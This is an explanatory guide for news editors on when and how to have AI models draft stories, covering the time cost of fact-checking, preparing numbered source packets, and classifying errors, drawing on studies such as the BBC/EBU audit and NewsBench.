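Few newsrooms have timed drafting. Bay City News (2026), a news agency in the San Francisco area, did so from August to October 2025. Its overnight editor, Gabe Agcaoli, used Google's Gemini to write briefs of under 250 words from media advisories and from the agency's events calendar, whose entries staff had already verified. He gave the model 100 of the agency's own briefs as examples and recorded how long the drafts took to correct. He did not publish any of the drafts.

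Agcaoli took less than five minutes to write and check briefs on sport and community events. Briefs on infrastructure or science took about ten, because he had to verify technical claims such as why road surfaces buckle. Political and legal briefs took at least ten and worried him most. For one of these, the model was given a simple advisory about a procedural hearing involving a county sheriff, and it invented a background of confidential records, inmate deaths and a grand jury. A second editor spent more than eight minutes removing the false allegations. The agency concluded that its standard of checking left "little or no time saved", and Agcaoli wrote that he had felt like an auditor instead of a writer.

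Agcaoli's instructions made the test harder for the model by telling it to search the internet for background and explain why each event was significant, which required it to go beyond the material that people had verified. Models have also improved since. The ranking of stories by checking time will probably still hold, because an accusation takes longer to check than a kick-off time, whether a person or a model wrote it.

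Evidence from other newsrooms is mostly anecdotal. A *Dagbladet* journalist said that he now spends much less time on quotation stories. TV2's manager said that the quiz had taken less time than usual, although the intern who made it would have preferred to work by hand if she had had the time. At NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the Norwegian study gave up on the model because correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the job himself. His managers had already added parties and questions in the expectation that AI would help, which left him with "an insane amount of work". Dutch journalists interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025) said that AI saved time on the broad strokes but that its ideas often lacked depth. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported a firmer number from a Reuters spokesperson, who said that an AI tool had saved dozens of hours in a month, but that tool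 transcribed video rather than drafting stories.

### The time arithmetic

Whether a draft saves time depends on how many claims it contains and how long each takes to check. Let *W* be the minutes a reporter needs to write the story herself, *P* the minutes to prepare the material for the model, *n* the number of claims, *c* the minutes to check each one, and *R* the minutes of rewriting. Drafting saves time only if

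*P* + *n* × *c* + *R* < *W*.

These numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose a report of a council meeting has 18 claims and would take an hour to write without a model. With a model, preparing the notes takes 5 minutes, checking takes 2 minutes a claim, and rewriting takes 10 minutes. The total is 5 + 18 × 2 + 10 = 51 minutes, which saves 9 minutes. If each check took two and a half minutes, the saving would disappear.

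A contested political story might have 40 claims that each take 3 minutes to check, because the checker has to find the passage in a transcript and read what surrounds it. Checking would take 120 minutes, and 10 minutes of preparation and 20 of rewriting would bring the total to 150. A reporter who could write the story in two hours would lose half an hour by using the model.

Handwritten stories need checking too, though, and a fair comparison counts that on the other side. If a newsroom spends *h* minutes on each claim in a story that a reporter wrote from her own notes, the condition becomes

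*P* + *n* × *c* + *R* < *W* + *n* × *h*.

If checking handwritten copy takes half a minute a claim, drafting with a model saves 18 minutes on the council story instead of 9, and loses 10 minutes on the political story instead of 30. At 45 seconds a claim, the political story breaks even. So an editor cannot rule out political drafting on time alone, at least in a newsroom that checks its handwritten copy carefully.

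Published mistakes also take time to fix. If one council story in twenty needs a correction, and each correction takes three hours of phone calls and rewriting, that adds an average of 9 minutes a story, enough to cancel the whole saving in the first calculation.

A newsroom can make drafting look more efficient by checking less. The TV2 intern asked the tool follow-up questions when something looked wrong to her, but didn't always ask otherwise. Dynamics of Writing says more generally that people who oversee automation tend to pay less attention to detail. When a newsroom reports a large saving without saying how it checked, some of the saving may have come from reducing *c*.

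### Five questions before assigning a draft

The arguments above reduce to five questions that an editor can answer in a minute or two, before anyone pastes notes into a model.

1. **What is the source material?** A complete record, such as a results table or a full transcript, gives the model little reason to add anything and gives the checker something to check against. With a three-line advisory, the only way to reach 250 words is to bring in material from elsewhere. If the story needs more facts, somebody has to report them first.

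2. **How many claims will the story make, and how long will each take to check?** Put rough numbers into the inequality. If the saving is only a few minutes, write the story by hand, because the estimates are not that precise.

3. **Who gets hurt if a claim is wrong?** A wrong score annoys fans. A false accusation can ruin somebody and put the newsroom in court. Agcaoli changed a single word in a draft about San Francisco taxi permits, from "now-worthless" to "devalued", because he thought the original legally risky. Where an error could do serious damage to an identifiable person, a reporter should write the story.

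4. **Does the story rest on judgement about contested matters?** If reasonable people would dispute what comes first, what to call things or whose account gets more space, then the wording is part of the judgement and a person should do it. This applies to short pieces too.

5. **Will somebody who knows the reporting check the draft?** That means the person who attended the meeting or made the calls. If nobody can do it before publication, the model should not draft the story, however simple it looks. In July 2025 the *Wisconsin State Journal* ran a front-page Sunday story about a downtown development plan with quotations from a source who did not exist. The paper blamed unauthorised AI use and fired the reporter. She said that the company had put the software on her computer without training her or giving her a written policy. Whoever was at fault, nobody who could have recognised a false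 source stopped the story.

An editor can use these questions only if she is free to answer no. Where AI use is itself a target, deciding that a person should write a story can hurt someone's career. Norway's *VG* required its journalists to run any new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague, and aimed to have 80 percent of them using AI. One *Plain Dealer* staffer was criticised in an annual review for not using AI enough.

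### Typical stories on the scale

The table applies the questions to six common kinds of story. The placements are judgements, and a newsroom with unusual staff might move one or two.

| Story | Source material | Claims | Harm if wrong | Contested judgement | Who drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Official forecast data | Few, checked in seconds | Low, except for warnings | None | Model or template |
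| Sports result | Score sheet | A dozen or so, quick | Low | Little | Model |
| Council minutes | Minutes, perhaps a recording | About 20, moderate | Moderate | Some, in what comes first | Model, if somebody who attended picks the facts |
| Court ruling | The judgment | Moderate number, slow | High, for the parties | Some, in what the ruling means | Reporter |
| Campaign speech | Transcript | Many, slow | High, for the candidate and voters | High | Reporter |
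| Investigation | Interviews, documents, confidential sources | Hundreds | Very high | High | Reporter |

A storm warning is riskier to draft with a model than a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, because people use it to decide whether to leave home. The forecaster's own wording is usually the best text for a warning, and a newsroom can copy it exactly without a model.

A story drafted from council minutes can miss what mattered at the meeting without anyone noticing, though minutes are where drafting is most tempting. The minutes might record that a library closure passed by seven votes to four but leave out that forty residents came to object, or that one councillor wept. Nicholas Diakopoulos told Oremus and Nover that people in Cleveland might end up with a good sense of what happened and a poor one of why it mattered. A reporter who attended can prevent this by choosing the eight facts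 herself. If nobody went, the newsroom can still publish a short account of the votes, which is better than nothing for a town that otherwise gets no coverage, provided that somebody checks it against the minutes and the text makes clear that they are its only source.

A model can get a court judgment wrong, even though the text is complete, public and carefully worded, because legal terms have technical meanings. Agcaoli found that Gemini misinterpreted such terms. A reader who takes "the court dismissed the appeal" to mean that the court believed the other side's facts now believes something false about a real person. A specialist who has read the ruling could reasonably have a model draft the paragraphs on the case's history and write the rest herself.

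A story about a candidate's speech needs more checking than usual, because the checker has to find out both whether the candidate made each claim and whether it is true. The reporter also has to decide which of the candidate's many claims to include, and supporters and opponents would choose differently.

Nobody in this debate seriously proposes having a model write investigations. Diakopoulos said that AI has proved useful for gathering and analysing data in such work, but that its value for writing in-depth stories is unproven. People still do most of the writing on Quinn's more in-depth stories, and he described part of the experiment as finding the point at which a story becomes too complex for the rewrite desk to be efficient. Complexity is a sensible limit, but it would not have kept the model from drafting the story on the sheriff's hearing, which was a calendar entry and about as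 simple as news gets.

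## Preparing the sources and instructions for a draft

The brief on the sheriff's hearing went wrong partly because the instructions led the model to go beyond the advisory it was working from. A reporter preparing a draft has to decide which facts the model gets and what it may do with them.

### Memory, web search and supplied material

If a reporter asks for 300 words on the closure of the Mill Road library and attaches no sources, the model has only what it retained from training. That won't include a vote held last Tuesday, and older facts may be out of date. In the summer of 2025, the *LA Sentinel* ran an article that mentioned "former President Trump" while he was in office. Russell and colleagues found the mistake after their detector had labelled the article AI-generated. A model trained before January 2025 would be likely to make that mistake.

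In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots each day for two weeks in February 2026, using multiple-choice questions written from that day's BBC stories. The chatbots they tested without web search got 51 to 61 percent right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Because the models' training had ended before the events took place, these scores show that the models were good at picking plausible answers. In a news draft, the same ability can produce false sentences that look true.

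With search turned on, the scores rose to between 89 and 97 percent. But writing an article is harder than picking from a list, and when the researchers repeated the test for one day without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 70. More than 70 percent of the errors in the main test occurred because the chatbot found no useful page or found the wrong one. For example, a BBC Hindi story said that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered 10 to 12 percent from English pages on the same subject. Searches failed most often on very local details, which is a problem for reporters covering a town council. A search about a library closure may well return last year's budget or a different town's library.

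Models that search also tend to accept mistakes in the question. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent dropped to between 19 and 70 percent, and the worst accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. A reporter who misremembers which councillor proposed the closure, and puts the wrong name in her instructions, will probably get a well-written draft that repeats the error.

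A search also involves choosing sources, usually out of the reporter's sight. Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026), in *Robo-Reporters*, gave 50 reporting tasks to four *agents*, programs in which a model plans and carries out several steps by itself. All four ran on the same model, and their average accuracy ranged from 71 to 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers could fully trace how sources were chosen in only one agent, which discarded 71.7 percent of the sources it consulted. Two of the others were built on ready-made software that hid this filtering. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) argues that models have built-in preferences among sources that affect what they write.

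Giving a model the source material and telling it to use nothing else is the safest method, but the model can still add unsupported claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested tools on questions about a set of documents. NotebookLM, a Google product that works from files the user uploads, added unsupported material in 13 percent of its responses, and ChatGPT and Gemini did so in 40 percent. Today's models would probably do better, so the kinds of error are more useful to know than the rates. The tools added confident analysis that the documents didn't support and restated opinions as fact, but they rarely invented people or got numbers wrong.

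### Assembling the packet

A reporter who wants a draft from supplied material should put together a packet of short, numbered items, each with a fact or two and its source (her notes, the recording, page 4 of the budget paper). This takes longer than pasting in everything she has, but it allows every sentence in the draft to cite a specific item. She should leave out anything a confidential source told her that could identify that person, since the packet may go to an outside company's servers.

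Quotations need special care. One article that Russell and colleagues checked, in the *Suncoast News* in Florida, covered a board of commissioners meeting, and most of its quotations do not appear in the meeting's transcript. Many are close paraphrases inside quotation marks. The reporter should check each quotation against the recording, since transcription software makes mistakes too, and mark it as text for the model to copy exactly. It is even safer to have the model write only the item's number where the quotation belongs, and then paste in the words by hand.

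The packet should also state the story's main point and list what the reporter doesn't know. Without that list, the model can't tell an unanswered question from a detail she thought unimportant.

Telling a model to add nothing is not enough to keep unsupported claims out of a draft. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 6,237 BBC and AP articles. An agent received the headline, the date and the first-hand material, and could search an archive for background. Its instructions allowed only evidence it had retrieved, and a program then compared the finished text with that evidence. In a story about Kirsty Maclean, a Scotland midfielder who had joined Liverpool, the BBC wrote that she had 10 caps. The model's version gave her "multiple caps" and added that her "technical flair" should strengthen the midfield,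 which the BBC article doesn't say. The program checked whether the text was similar in meaning to the evidence, not whether the evidence proved it, so a sentence praising a player could probably pass if it resembled one about her career.

### A sample instruction and its result

The following packet, instruction and draft are invented. The packet has five items and one known gap:

- **N1**, notes: the council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library on 31 March.
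- **N2**, notes: about 40 residents came. Nine spoke, all against the closure.
- **T1**, recording, exact quotation from Councillor Dana Reeve: "We are paying for a building that is empty most afternoons."
- **T2**, recording, exact quotation from librarian Tom Okafor: "On a wet Tuesday we are the warmest room in town."
- **D1**, budget paper, page 4: officers estimate that closing the library would save £180,000 a year.
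- **Not known**: whether the estimate includes redundancy pay.

The instruction might read:

> Write a news story of up to 120 words using only the items above. Do not search the web or add background from memory. Open with the vote to close the library. After each sentence, give the number of the item that supports it. If no item does, leave the sentence out. Copy quotations exactly, without shortening, joining or correcting them. Keep opinions and estimates attributed to whoever gave them. Do not say why the vote matters or what will happen next unless an item says so. If the story needs a fact that is missing, write GAP and name the fact. A short story is fine. At the end, list the items you did not use.

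A model might return the sentences on the left, which the reporter then goes through.

| Generated text | Item | What the reporter does |
|---|---|---|
| The town council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library on 31 March. | N1 | Keeps it. |
| The closure will save £180,000 a year. | D1 | Changes it to "Council officers estimate that the closure would save £180,000 a year", because the budget paper gives an estimate. |
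| GAP: does the saving include redundancy pay? | None | Rings the finance office. |
| "We are paying for a building that is empty most afternoons," said Councillor Dana Reeve. | T1 | Keeps it. |
| Residents voiced strong opposition, highlighting the library's vital role in the community. | N2 | Replaces it with "Nine residents spoke, all against the closure". Nothing in the notes mentions a vital role. |
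| Not used: T2 | None | Adds the librarian's quotation. Without it the story quotes a councillor who wants the closure and nobody who opposes it. |

The instruction forbade the faults in the second and fifth rows, but a model may still commit them. Instructions make such faults rarer, and the item numbers make them quicker to find. A sentence with an item number can still be false, as the £180,000 shows. In *Data Journalist Agent*, Lin, El and colleagues (2026) describe their own, much more elaborate system, which links each sentence of an article to a line of code or a web address. They too say that the links let a reader trace a claim but don't establish that it is correct. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

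Asking for a list of unused items takes one line and reveals omissions that are otherwise very hard to see. An editor reading only the finished story would have no reason to notice that the librarian had been left out.

### The angle

The reporter wrote the opening point into the instruction herself, and she should not delegate that choice. The *angle* of a story is the point it makes, which determines what goes first and what gets left out. Choosing it is the main editorial decision. The same packet could support a story about a council saving £180,000, one about forty residents who failed to save their library, or one about a council that hasn't said what the closure will cost in redundancy pay, and all three could be accurate in every sentence.

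Models have been fairly weak at choosing angles and sources. Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?*, collected some 250,000 press releases and 650,000 news articles about them, and compared journalists' choices with models' suggestions. Articles that challenged a release or put it in context tended to take more creative angles and use more sources. The models' suggestions were less creative than the journalists' choices, and matched them better on angles than on sources. A likely reason is that a release contains most of what a model needs to guess an obvious angle, but doesn't name critics such as a former employee who disputes it.

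The models in that study are now old, and later tests give a more mixed picture. Chien and colleagues compared the background their agents retrieved with the background BBC and AP journalists used. On a scale where 1 means an identical selection, the best agent scored 0.23. The researchers point out that a different selection isn't necessarily worse, and a model acting as judge often rated generated articles above the human ones. Its ratings matched people's on 72 percent of the pairs that both rated. It is more telling that the agents never removed material from their drafts, although they could, because cutting is a large part of how a reporter settles on an angle.

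Lin and colleagues ran a newer test on 18 datasets that journalists or data enthusiasts had already written up. Their system received the data without an angle and had to find one. On average it covered about half of the claims in the human article, and about a third of its own claims appeared in that article. It covered the most human claims, 73 percent, for short *Economist* pieces built on a single statistic, and fewer for the long visual essays of *The Pudding*. Of 53 readers who saw a pair of articles without knowing which was which, 39 preferred the generated one. The researchers still concluded that people were clearly better at choosing an angle.

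Readers probably preferred the generated articles in large part for their presentation and visible sourcing, since those articles had their biggest lead in transparency scores. The overlap figures may also overstate the system's performance, because it could search the web and 14 of its 18 articles cited the human-written article they were compared with.

Models are more useful for testing an angle than for choosing one. A journalist interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) told the model "to think beyond the structure I have proposed", because it tended to agree with whatever approach the journalist started with. So a reporter might ask which items in the packet count against her main point, or who is missing from the story. She still has to judge the answers. Local journalists in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026)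 wanted more control over angles and said that some of what they know about their areas isn't online.

### An experiment with automated reports

Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025), in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, built a system that gathered source material and wrote from it. They first interviewed 12 journalists at Finnish and international outlets, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. The journalists relied on the messaging service Telegram for early news, but could not keep up with the volume of posts and often could not read Russian or Ukrainian. They wanted a program to filter and summarise the posts, but only if it linked to the originals.

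The resulting tool, TeleFlash, collected the previous day's messages from more than 170 Telegram channels at six each morning. A keyword filter picked out those that mentioned Finland in English, Russian or Ukrainian. An OpenAI model summarised them, a second instruction produced a Finnish translation of the summary, and the system posted both versions to a shared workspace. The researchers describe it as agentic, but it followed the same steps every day. This is arguably an advantage in a newsroom, because an editor can see where each message came from.

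Their instructions include several good ideas. The model had to cite the number of the message behind each statement, and the software turned those numbers into links. It had to present information as claims made by a channel. On a quiet day it had to write only "Nothing newsworthy was mentioned the last day", which gave it an alternative to padding. The model was also supposed to focus on "verified developments", but nothing in the system verified anything. A link to a Telegram post shows only that the channel made a claim, which may be false.

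The pilot produced little evidence about whether the tool helped. The researchers invited more than 30 journalists, and 11 joined. Some found the workspace unfamiliar or skipped the guidance, and nobody filled in the feedback survey, although the researchers could see people reading the reports. In one case, two posts mentioned the same person, but the summary implied that they were about two different people. A reporter can guard against this error by adding a list to the packet with one line for each person, giving the full name, the role and any other names that appear in the documents. The researchers also could not tell why the model classified one message as newsworthy and another as not, so they could not know what it had wrongly left out.

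### Sources that a model wrote

Even a carefully prepared packet may contain generated text, like the quotation in the *Calexico Chronicle* that looked machine-written. Russell and colleagues ran their detector on the longer quotations in 30,462 articles and flagged at least one as machine-written in 3.4 percent of the articles they had labelled human-written. Detectors are less reliable on short passages, so some of these will be false alarms. But it is now ordinary for a press officer to have a chatbot write a superintendent's reaction to a grant.

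Such a statement is genuine if the superintendent approved it, and a newspaper can print it, but it isn't evidence that she said those words to anybody or has thought much about the grant. The packet should label it as an emailed statement, and the article should say "in a statement". If the story depends on what she thinks, the reporter should phone her and ask a question the statement doesn't answer.

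Outside material such as press releases is a bigger difficulty, because it can make up most of what a model receives. *Developing Story* (2024) matched a public collection of chatbot conversations with articles published by two news agencies. At one agency, 83 of the 137 items that journalists gave the model came from outside, including press releases, official reports and other outlets' articles. At the other, 21 of 45 did. The published articles stayed close to the drafts, with a median score of 0.62 on a measure of matching word sequences where 1 means identical text. This is early evidence from two agencies, and it doesn't show how much reporting went into each story. A newsroom that drafts from releases should at least label every item it gives the model with the organisation that issued it, and tell the model to attribute each claim to that organisation.

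Rewriting can also make one source look like several. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles in their collection that were copies or near-copies of others. Their detector labelled 3.1 percent of the exact copies AI-generated, but 14.3 percent of the near-copies, which suggests that some outlets use models to reword stories from elsewhere. A model that searches for confirmation of a company's claim may find four articles that are all based on the company's own release. Before counting them as support, the reporter should look for the person or document each one relies on. If they all rely on the release, she has only one source.

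The same weakness lets somebody plant a false story. Anyone can now fill a website with plausible generated local news under invented bylines, as the *Argonaut* appears to have done, and add one false claim about a candidate. A planted page is unlikely to outweigh thousands of reports on a national event, but it may be the only page a search finds about a small town's planning dispute. For stories like that, the reporter should turn off web search when drafting, open pages herself, and add one to the packet only after she finds out who runs the site.

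## Checking a generated draft for accuracy

When the draft comes back, the checker should compare it with the packet of numbered items it was written from before she edits for style, so that she doesn't polish sentences that may have to be cut.

### Splitting the draft into claims

A sentence can hold several claims, and a checker who ticks it off whole may pass a false one along with the true ones. Suppose a model working from the Mill Road library packet had returned this sentence (invented, like the packet):

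> Librarian Tom Okafor told the 40 residents who opposed the closure that the library was "the warmest room in town on a wet Tuesday", and the council will save £180,000 a year when the building shuts in April.

It makes at least six claims, and only the first matches the packet.

| Claim | What the packet has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Okafor is the librarian. | T2 gives his name and job. | Supported |
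| He was speaking to the residents. | T2 doesn't give his audience. | Unsupported |
| Forty residents opposed the closure. | About 40 came. Nine spoke, all against (N2). | Unsupported |
| He used the quoted words. | "On a wet Tuesday we are the warmest room in town" (T2). | Contradicted |
| The council will save £180,000 a year. | Council officers estimate this (D1). | Misattributed |
| The building shuts in April. | It shuts on 31 March (N1). | Contradicted |

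Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, used software to split thousands of chatbot answers into claims, following rules that a person can also apply by hand. Each claim has to make sense by itself, be specific enough to check, assert one thing and keep the meaning of the original sentence. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, also had their software replace every pronoun with a name, which makes it easier to notice when "he" refers to the wrong man.

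Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit of chatbots by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), includes an example. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation following the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, whose conviction a court quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. But the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. If a checker splits the sentence into "a court cleared Sullivan" and "police are investigating again", both claims are true, but "following" is wrong and makes the police look slower than they were. Words such as "after", "because" and "despite" are claims too and need their own lines in the list.

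### Five kinds of error

It helps to label each claim that fails, because different errors need different repairs.

A claim is *contradicted* if it conflicts with the source material, as the April closing date did. The checker can usually correct it from the packet, but she should first make sure the packet is right. Xia and colleagues found a summary that was correct even though it contradicted its article. The article had given a chapter title as the title of Anthony Fauci's book, and the summary gave the real title.

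A claim is *unsupported* if nothing in the source material confirms or denies it. It may well be true, but somebody has to either find a source for it and add that to the packet, or cut the claim. Unsupported claims about motives deserve particular suspicion. In one summary that Xia and colleagues read, Donald Trump had declined to name the cities where immigration raids would take place "due to security concerns", but the article gave no reason.

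A claim is *misattributed* if the draft credits it to the wrong person, or to nobody when it is somebody's opinion or estimate. This often happens when a model shortens a text by merging two speakers. One article quoted a rights advocate who expected about 200 agents to begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, and reported that local officials expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's details to both the advocate and the officials. To fix this, the checker has to separate the speakers again.

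A claim is *outdated* if it used to be true. When the BBC/EBU researchers asked chatbots in May 2025 who the pope was, some answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis, who had died in April, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Another Copilot answer described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Comparing that claim with its source would not reveal the error, so every item in the packet needs a date.

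A draft is *misleading by omission* if every claim in it is correct but it leaves the reader believing something false. This is the hardest kind of error to catch, because there is no faulty sentence to mark.

### Quotations, names, numbers and dates

Once each claim has a source, the checker rereads the draft for small details that are easy to miss when reading for meaning.

She should begin with quotations. She searches the transcript for the exact words and treats any quotation she can't find as wrong until she shows otherwise. She then listens to the recording to confirm who was speaking and what the person was answering. The BBC/EBU researchers found significant problems with quotations in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained any. The share was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot.

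Some of these quotations were invented. Gemini put quotation marks around a description of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as Putin's "bridgehead" in the EU, but the phrase does not appear in the source it cited. Others were slightly altered. When quoting a satirical Radio France segment about Elon Musk, Gemini changed the tense of a verb and added the words "no, no". Someone who had heard the segment might easily have accepted the altered version.

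The checker then compares every name, number and date with the packet, character by character. She recalculates any figure the model derived, such as a percentage change or a person's age. She checks job titles separately because people leave their posts. ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg secretary general of NATO after both had left office.

Words such as "all", "most", "never" and "first" need to be checked as carefully as numbers. One article reported that Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, but its summary stated that he had made none. Verbs in stories about the law need the same care. Gemini's answer to BBC researchers stated that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the change in the law banned selling them.

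### What the draft leaves out

The checker can start with the list of unused items that the reporter requested from the model. She can then reread the packet from the perspective of each person in the story and ask what that person would complain was missing. Councillor Reeve would probably be happy with a story that quoted her on the library's empty afternoons and left out the nine residents who spoke against the closure, but the residents would not. A 120-word story has to leave out most of the packet, so the test is whether a missing fact would change what a reader concludes.

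Condensing a text tends to remove its qualifications. Xia and colleagues compared the emotional tone of news articles with that of their summaries, then read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did. Usually the summary had stated a criticism or threat more bluntly and with weaker hedging. Summaries that became more negative had mostly left out mitigating context, which a summary can do without stating anything false. For example, one article began by reporting that firefighters had a blaze under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

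The BBC/EBU journalists judged that 14 percent of chatbot answers had significant problems with context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports the same weakness in three audits. Chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

### How often summaries depart from their articles

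Xia and colleagues ran the large test closest to drafting from supplied material. They collected 13,777 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and had each browser's built-in assistant summarise it, producing 41,331 summaries. A language model, GPT-5.5, then split each summary into sentences and compared every sentence with the article.

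In the average summary, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The other 14.7 percent were unverifiable, meaning the article neither confirmed nor ruled out something in the sentence. Edge did best, with 88.3 percent supported, followed by Comet with 83.4 and Chrome with 76.6. Accuracy hardly varied with the politics of the outlet.

The article supported every sentence in only 42 percent of Comet's summaries, 25 percent of Edge's and 12 percent of Chrome's. Edge has a better average than Comet but fewer fully supported summaries, probably because its summaries are longer or its errors are spread across more of them.

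To classify these errors, one of the researchers read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 that the article did not fully support. Attribution errors were the largest group, with 51. Another 38 sentences contained accurate background that the model had added, or information from elsewhere on the web page, such as the title of a video. Only nine sentences were pure invention, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten was affected.

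An editor might therefore expect to question roughly two sentences in a ten-sentence draft, and to find an invention in one draft out of ten. Errors could be more common in drafting than in summarising, because a packet of notes is harder to work from than a finished article, whose author has already sorted out who said what. They could also be less common, because a newsroom can tell the model to add nothing from outside the packet, whereas the researchers used the browsers' standard summary requests. The study doesn't show which difference matters more.

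The unverifiable sentences matter more to a newsroom than to somebody skimming the news in a browser. Most were harmless, and Xia and colleagues reasonably conclude that the summaries are broadly accurate. But an editor has to check a sentence before printing it, even if it is probably harmless, and that takes time whether or not the sentence turns out to be true.

### False claims in answers about politics

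Wilde and colleagues, who work with Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether models' claims are true, rather than whether they match a particular article. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information, and used the interviews to write standards for factuality, source quality and neutrality. Specialists applied the standards to sample answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then adjusted automatic judges built on language models to reproduce the experts' verdicts.

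The NewsBench benchmark has 3,135 prompts. Almost half came from Reddit, social media and other places where people discuss politics. Experts wrote about a quarter, including some meant to cause errors, and the rest are synthetic. About a third concern current events. The published results cover four models, in the versions available on 10 May 2026, which answered every prompt with access to web search. The judge marked a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and gave ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt.

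| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with a false claim | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.86 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.47 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.00 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.03 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 81.5 |

Claude had the best sources but the highest rate of false claims, while GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of false claims with sources barely better than Grok's. This is possible because the source score depends only on the kind of source cited, such as an official record, scholarly article, news report or forum post, and on whether a state controls the outlet. It doesn't measure whether the cited page supports the claim. A model can cite a budget document and misread it, and official documents may even be easier to misread than a news report whose author has already explained them. Someone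 still needs to check a draft against its sources, even if they are all government records.

The ranking of the models is also a little unreliable because the judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that came out best. If GPT-5.5 has a fact wrong, it might both write the false claim and approve it.

NewsBench's figures probably overstate how often models make false claims when drafting from supplied notes, because the models it tested had to find their own material. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots almost always gave the right answer once they had found the right page. But NewsBench's figures count a true statement as correct even if the model added it without a source, a fault that newsrooms care about. This difference in scoring also explains most of the apparent conflict with Xia and colleagues' results, because their software failed a whole sentence if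 one detail in it was missing from the article, even if the detail was true.

### The audit by public broadcasters

The BBC/EBU audit found worse results, but it tested older products on a different task. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the chatbot separated opinion from fact and avoided adding its own slant. Of these answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy.

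The 45 percent figure includes answers with significant sourcing problems, so an answer that gave no source could count even if everything in it was true. This means the figure is not an ordinary error rate. Gemini was about as accurate as the others, and its 76 percent was mostly due to sourcing.

The BBC had run an earlier version on its own, using answers from December 2024. By the second round, the share of its answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31 to 25 percent. The first round used paid versions of three of the four chatbots, so the like-for-like improvement may have been larger. In July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in its case for regulation, so it had probably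 not repeated the audit by then.

The audit has little bearing on drafting from a packet, but it is a good warning for reporters who ask a chatbot for a paragraph of background. It also shows which claims need the most careful checking. Journalists found significant problems, not counting sourcing, in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll changes daily and reports disagree, so a draft should say who made the count and when.

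### From error rates to printed errors

An error rate per claim can look reassuringly small. To see what it means for a newsroom, let *r* be the share of claims that are false, *n* the number of claims in a draft, and *c* the share of false claims that the checker catches. The average number of false claims that reach print in each article is then

*r* × *n* × (1 − *c*).

At GPT-5.5's rate in NewsBench, a draft has 0.0085 × 13.86 = 0.12 false claims on average. If the checker catches 80 percent of them, about 2.4 are published per 100 articles. At Claude Opus 4.7's rate, a draft has 0.043 × 17.03 = 0.73 false claims, and about 15 are published per 100 articles with the same checker. These products are approximate because NewsBench averages the percentage of false claims in each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

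The 80 percent is an assumption, chosen only to make the sum concrete. The result depends heavily on it:

| Model | False claims per draft | Printed per 100 articles if the checker catches 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.35 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.69 | 34.4 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 3.7 |

A newsroom using the worst of these models with a very good checker does better than one using the best model with a careless checker. Choosing a better model is still the easier improvement, since it takes no extra time.

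The same figures show whether errors come singly or in groups. If each claim were false independently of the others, the share of drafts with at least one false claim would be

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

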